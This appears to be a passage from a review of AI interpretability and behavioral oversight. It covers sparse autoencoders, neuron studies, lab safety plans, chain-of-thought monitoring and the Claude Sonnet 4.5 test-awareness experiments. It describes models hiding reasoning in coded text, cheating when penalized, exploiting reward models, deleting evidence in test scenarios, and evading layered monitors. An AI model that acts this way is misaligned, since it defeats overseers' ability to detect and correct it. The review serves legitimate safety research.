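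Nanda agreed that a capable deceptive model could say whatever people wanted to hear, and that faking its internal computation seemed much harder. But he thought people were holding behavioral tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. Superposition and the errors in existing tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and expected neither approach to reach it for superintelligence without a breakthrough.

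He also thought behavioral methods could improve. Researchers could edit a model's chain of thought so that the model believes it is not being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability was probably not his first choice for early transformative systems, which would be less capable than superintelligence. He thought reading the chain of thought offered easier gains. He still wanted to include interpretability because it might catch problems that other methods miss.

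Nanda was not confident in this forecast, because a new way of training models could make them easier to understand, and he felt unable to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. His argument is strongest against the claim that looking inside a model will give certainty, and is less useful for judging how much interpretability would add to behavioral tests.

### The pivot and a defense of full understanding

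In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said that over the previous year they had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to working on problems that matter directly for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. They wanted work that would be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five, in case AGI came soon.

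They gave several reasons. Models had begun to show behavior worth studying directly, such as scheming and recognizing tests. Most interpretability tools worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. SAEs still made substantial errors in reconstructing a model's activity, with no sign that these errors would go away. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part was doing.

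The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on measures such as reconstruction error. They later decided that these measures had taught them little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible. They recommended choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought. For example, when Anthropic needed to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently in tests, SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector, which is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity.

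Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in reply that researchers should keep pursuing full understanding. His evidence came from small language models trained with most of the connections between neurons set to zero. With fewer connections, researchers can isolate much smaller circuits that perform a given task and follow how they work. Gao admitted that every existing technique still scored zero on the strictest measures of understanding. His results make full understanding look more achievable in models built for the purpose, but developers also need to understand the models they use. Google DeepMind's team had seen no sign that models designed to be understandable would become cheap enough to replace the most capable ones.

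### New evidence about neurons in 2026

In 2026 several researchers questioned whether SAEs had been necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes as few active neurons as active SAE features. In October, Cammarata went further and argued that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition.

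Part of his case came from retraining Inception v1, the image model with the neuron for both cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After he improved the design in ordinary ways, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were. He concluded that the earlier difficulty had come from flaws in the old design and from weak tools.

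Cammarata also studied how neurons develop during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The figures are preliminary, and he noted that they depend on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single job.

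Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar pattern at Anthropic by studying what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron became active for questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model toward the word "John", since the program is John the Ripper. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a model's answer to a factual question still usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts.

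Cammarata and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what those neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Another model could use a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers acknowledged that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

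Critics doubted that this brings full understanding much closer. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, said that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

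Interpretability also gets harder as models grow. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons are needed at each step to keep the predictions of 23 open models nearly unchanged. In one family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear label, researchers still have to explain how more of them work together in larger models.

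The new findings reopen the ambitious aim by weakening one reason for abandoning it. If neurons are already understandable, researchers can study a network directly and avoid the errors that SAEs introduce. The practical advantage is smaller so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that classifiers trained on labeled examples usually detect harmful text better than neurons do, much as they had outperformed SAE features in DeepMind's tests. But adjusting neurons changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, and neurons also helped find hidden behaviors.

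Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had shifted over the past year from trying to fully understand networks toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team made this shift partly because it considers interpretability more necessary for everyday safety work. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and chains of thought may miss more problems. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems.

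## How laboratories came to combine methods

By 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all planned to use behavioral oversight and interpretability together. They took the portfolio view that no single method will be reliable enough, so developers should use several imperfect ones. But people use the word "portfolio" for three different practices, and an argument for one may not support another.

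A laboratory may fund several lines of research because it cannot tell which will succeed. It may also layer safeguards, so that a harmful action has to get past both a monitor and limits on access before it does damage. An auditor may use several kinds of evidence to answer one question about a model, such as whether it has a hidden goal. Funding several lines of research succeeds if one of them works, but the value of layered safeguards and audits depends on how often all the checks miss the same problem.

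Suppose two checks each miss 10% of 1,000 problems. The first misses 100. If the checks fail independently, the second misses 10 of those, so 1% of all problems escape both. If the second misses half of those 100, 5% escape both. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, because the second check can miss 10% overall in either case. A second check that misses 30% of problems but fails independently of the first would let only 3% escape both. A laboratory with good behavioral tests may therefore gain more from a crude look at a model's internals than from another good behavioral test.

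It is hard to keep checks independent against a model that is trying to avoid detection, because it will look for actions that every check misses. Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of a million harmless actions, people may have to investigate almost 20,000 alarms instead of 10,000.

### The laboratories' plans

The idea of combining methods predates the disappointments of 2025. Irving and colleagues expected in 2018 to need other methods alongside debate. Anthropic described a "portfolio approach" in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, two years before Nanda argued for one. The company did not know how hard alignment would be. Existing techniques might nearly be enough, or the problem might be unsolvable, in which case Anthropic would try to gather the evidence and warn others. It planned research for a range of cases in between. Some of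 this research, including scalable oversight, was meant to make models safer, and some, including mechanistic interpretability, was meant to test whether they were safe. Anthropic compared the two kinds of research to a blue team that builds defenses and a red team that looks for holes in them.

Google DeepMind's plan relies more on layered defenses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) described two lines of defense against misaligned models. The first is to train an aligned model using AI-assisted oversight such as debate. Ideally, this oversight would be as good as that of a person who understood all the model's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to think about them. In the second, developers assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee they do not trust, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.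 Monitors that need little compute check everything and pass the most suspicious cases to more capable ones.

In this plan, interpretability supports both lines of defense but is not one itself. Shah and colleagues hoped it would expose misaligned models that pass behavioral tests, show whether a model's explanation matches its internal reasoning, and give human judges more information. They wrote that the field was still "quite nascent" and had not yet made any of these uses possible. Specialists in both approaches co-wrote the plan, including Nanda and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked on prover-estimator debate. Shah and colleagues considered the plan closest to Anthropic's 2023 approach, but with more emphasis on monitoring, security and training on a wide range of situations.

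OpenAI's superalignment team had also planned to combine methods. In its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Its later documents are more specific. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards that change as a model moves toward release. OpenAI keeps new models in isolated environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff start using them. Once a model is public, further safeguards address misuse and misalignment on a larger scale.

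Monitoring a model's internal activity has a modest but regular place in this system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with probes on that activity, then uses AI reviewers and investigators, and finally people. OpenAI therefore uses internal activity for everyday supervision without having achieved the full understanding that many interpretability researchers once wanted.

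### Why readable reasoning changed the argument

A chain of thought is text that a model produces, so reading it is a form of behavioral oversight. But it can also reveal some of the reasoning behind an answer, which people had hoped to get from interpretability. Reading chains of thought became much more important after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Other laboratories soon built similar models. These models worked through hard problems in writing, so a plan to cheat might appear in the text before the model acted on it.

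Shah and colleagues cited a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI in which models that cheated during training often wrote openly in their reasoning about exploiting the task. A monitor that read this reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only actions. Reading a chain of thought requires no theory of what neurons do and, unlike training a probe, no labeled examples. This weakened the case that developers needed interpretability to see past a model's final answers.

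A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Models can also learn to hide information in their text using simple codes. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor finds a bad thought, the model may learn to stop writing such thoughts down and cheat anyway. Shah and colleagues therefore suggested that developers might avoid training against the monitor. They expected reasoning to stay fairly readable by default, because models learn from so much human reasoning. But they thought unreadable reasoning might work better, in which case developers would have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable.

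In July 2025, researchers from several organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommended using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside existing safety methods. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was expanding its own use of the method. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that readable reasoning was becoming a less dependable way to oversee the most capable models.

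### An audit for a hidden objective

Amodei's main practical evidence for interpretability was an exercise that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic researchers first trained a language model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

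Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had its training data and its weights, which let them study its internals. The fourth could only send it prompts and read its replies. Only the three teams with fuller access found the objective. Between them, they used SAEs, prompts designed to bring out the behavior, and searches of the training data.

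This is good evidence that auditors do better with access to more than a model's outputs, but weak evidence that they need interpretability. Each team had either both the weights and the training data or neither. The training data contained documents about the very errors the model had learned to exploit, so a search could turn up strong clues. If a model acquired an objective by accident, its training data might not contain such documents. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each kind of access contributed.

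### Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test run shortly before the model's release. The test used 100 artificial scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically, often in its own interest. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be taking a test.

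To test whether this recognition explained the good behavior, Anthropic compared early and final versions of the model. Several SAE features had become more active in these scenarios during training, including features for suspicious content and fiction. The researchers also made simple steering vectors. For example, they subtracted the model's activity after the sentence "The following is a real scenario" from its activity after "The following is a fictional scenario". They then reran the scenarios, suppressing one feature or vector at a time.

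In every case, the model mentioned being tested less often. Suppressing some of the features and vectors also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most of the others, the rate was between zero and 5%. The model never misbehaved when the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength, which makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

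The 8–9% is the highest result from more than a dozen attempts, and the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning or suppressed its ethical tendencies along with its awareness of tests. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Results also varied by type of scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Steering raised its rate of misbehavior to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and steering left its rate of misbehavior at zero.

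Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained part of the good behavior but that the model's alignment had also improved. It noted that the model was not necessarily scheming, because recognizing a test might simply remind it of its principles. Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception in those tests were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

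Here, examining the model's internals revealed a weakness in a behavioral test that a perfect score had hidden. The researchers still needed behavioral testing to see what the steered model did. Their scenarios were also still artificial, and Anthropic said that even perfectly understanding the model's behavior in such scenarios would probably not be enough. It wanted more realistic tests, along with routine audits of internals before release. The problem soon came up again with Claude Haiku 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that it had withheld full results from one set of tests because the model so often recognized them as tests.

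### What the combined evidence supports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combined several kinds of evidence to argue that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. As part of this argument, it claimed that Anthropic's models were "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behavior generally. It gave four reasons, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Two of these reasons, each taken alone, made such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two made it only "somewhat unlikely".

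Concluding "very unlikely" from these judgments resembles the calculation with two checks, and the conclusion is strongest if no single cause could make all four reasons wrong. But Anthropic's experience with earlier models also depends partly on alignment tests, and the company listed as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes. A model good at recognizing tests could undermine more than one of the reasons.

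METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

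Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they examined its argument without testing the models. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Beth Barnes, one of the reviewers, had run the 2020 debate experiments.

Their conclusion matters because a case based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. Shah and colleagues had warned of this in 2025. They described four ways to argue that a model is safe. Developers can show that it cannot cause severe harm, that they would notice and stop an attempt, that its training gave it the right goals, or that they understand it well enough to certify its outputs as safe. The first argument suited the models of 2025, but they thought it might soon stop applying. They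 thought the field was far from being able to make the fourth, which would probably need major advances in interpretability.

OpenAI has also adopted the idea of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe. It called such cases "an aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report, thought people were discussing audits before anyone knew what to measure. She wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

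### Disagreement about the mix

Researchers can agree to combine methods and still disagree about how much effort each deserves. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers had spent years trying to explain networks part by part and had achieved little. They compared AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behavior people cannot reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They preferred to start with large-scale patterns of activity that correspond to a model's behavior, an approach that includes probes and steering vectors.

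In the Sonnet 4.5 tests, vectors made from pairs of short sentences worked without any detailed account of the network, which partly supports the case for simpler tools. But SAE features had also shown which concepts grew more active during training. That is some reason to keep funding tools for exploration, even if simpler ones do better on a defined task.

Other researchers worry that practical methods will stop working when they matter most. Leo Gao defends full understanding partly for this reason. John Wentworth made a related argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), about methods meant to keep a misaligned model from doing harm. He thought that catching an early model in a deliberate plot would address only a small part of the danger. He considered it more likely that people would ask early models how to align superintelligence, get research that looked right but was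 wrong, and act on it. Monitoring for sabotage would not help, because the models might not know their work was wrong.

Shah and colleagues did not claim that Google DeepMind's plan solves this problem, and they left the new risks of superintelligence for later work. They assumed that capabilities would not jump suddenly as developers added computing power and research effort, which would let developers test each generation of safeguards before needing the next. The time between generations may become very short, however, if AI helps with the research. They also supported longer-term research, such as a deeper science of how networks learn, though it might not be ready in time. How far practical methods can go therefore depends partly on whether people can still recognize good safety research when AI produces most of it, which is the problem that amplification and debate were meant to solve.

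It is hard to say how many researchers hold each of these views. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts about how oversight might weaken for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), but did not set out to count supporters of each method. The evidence that opinion has shifted comes mainly from the laboratories' plans and from individuals who explained why they changed their minds. These people are unusually influential but not a representative sample of the field.
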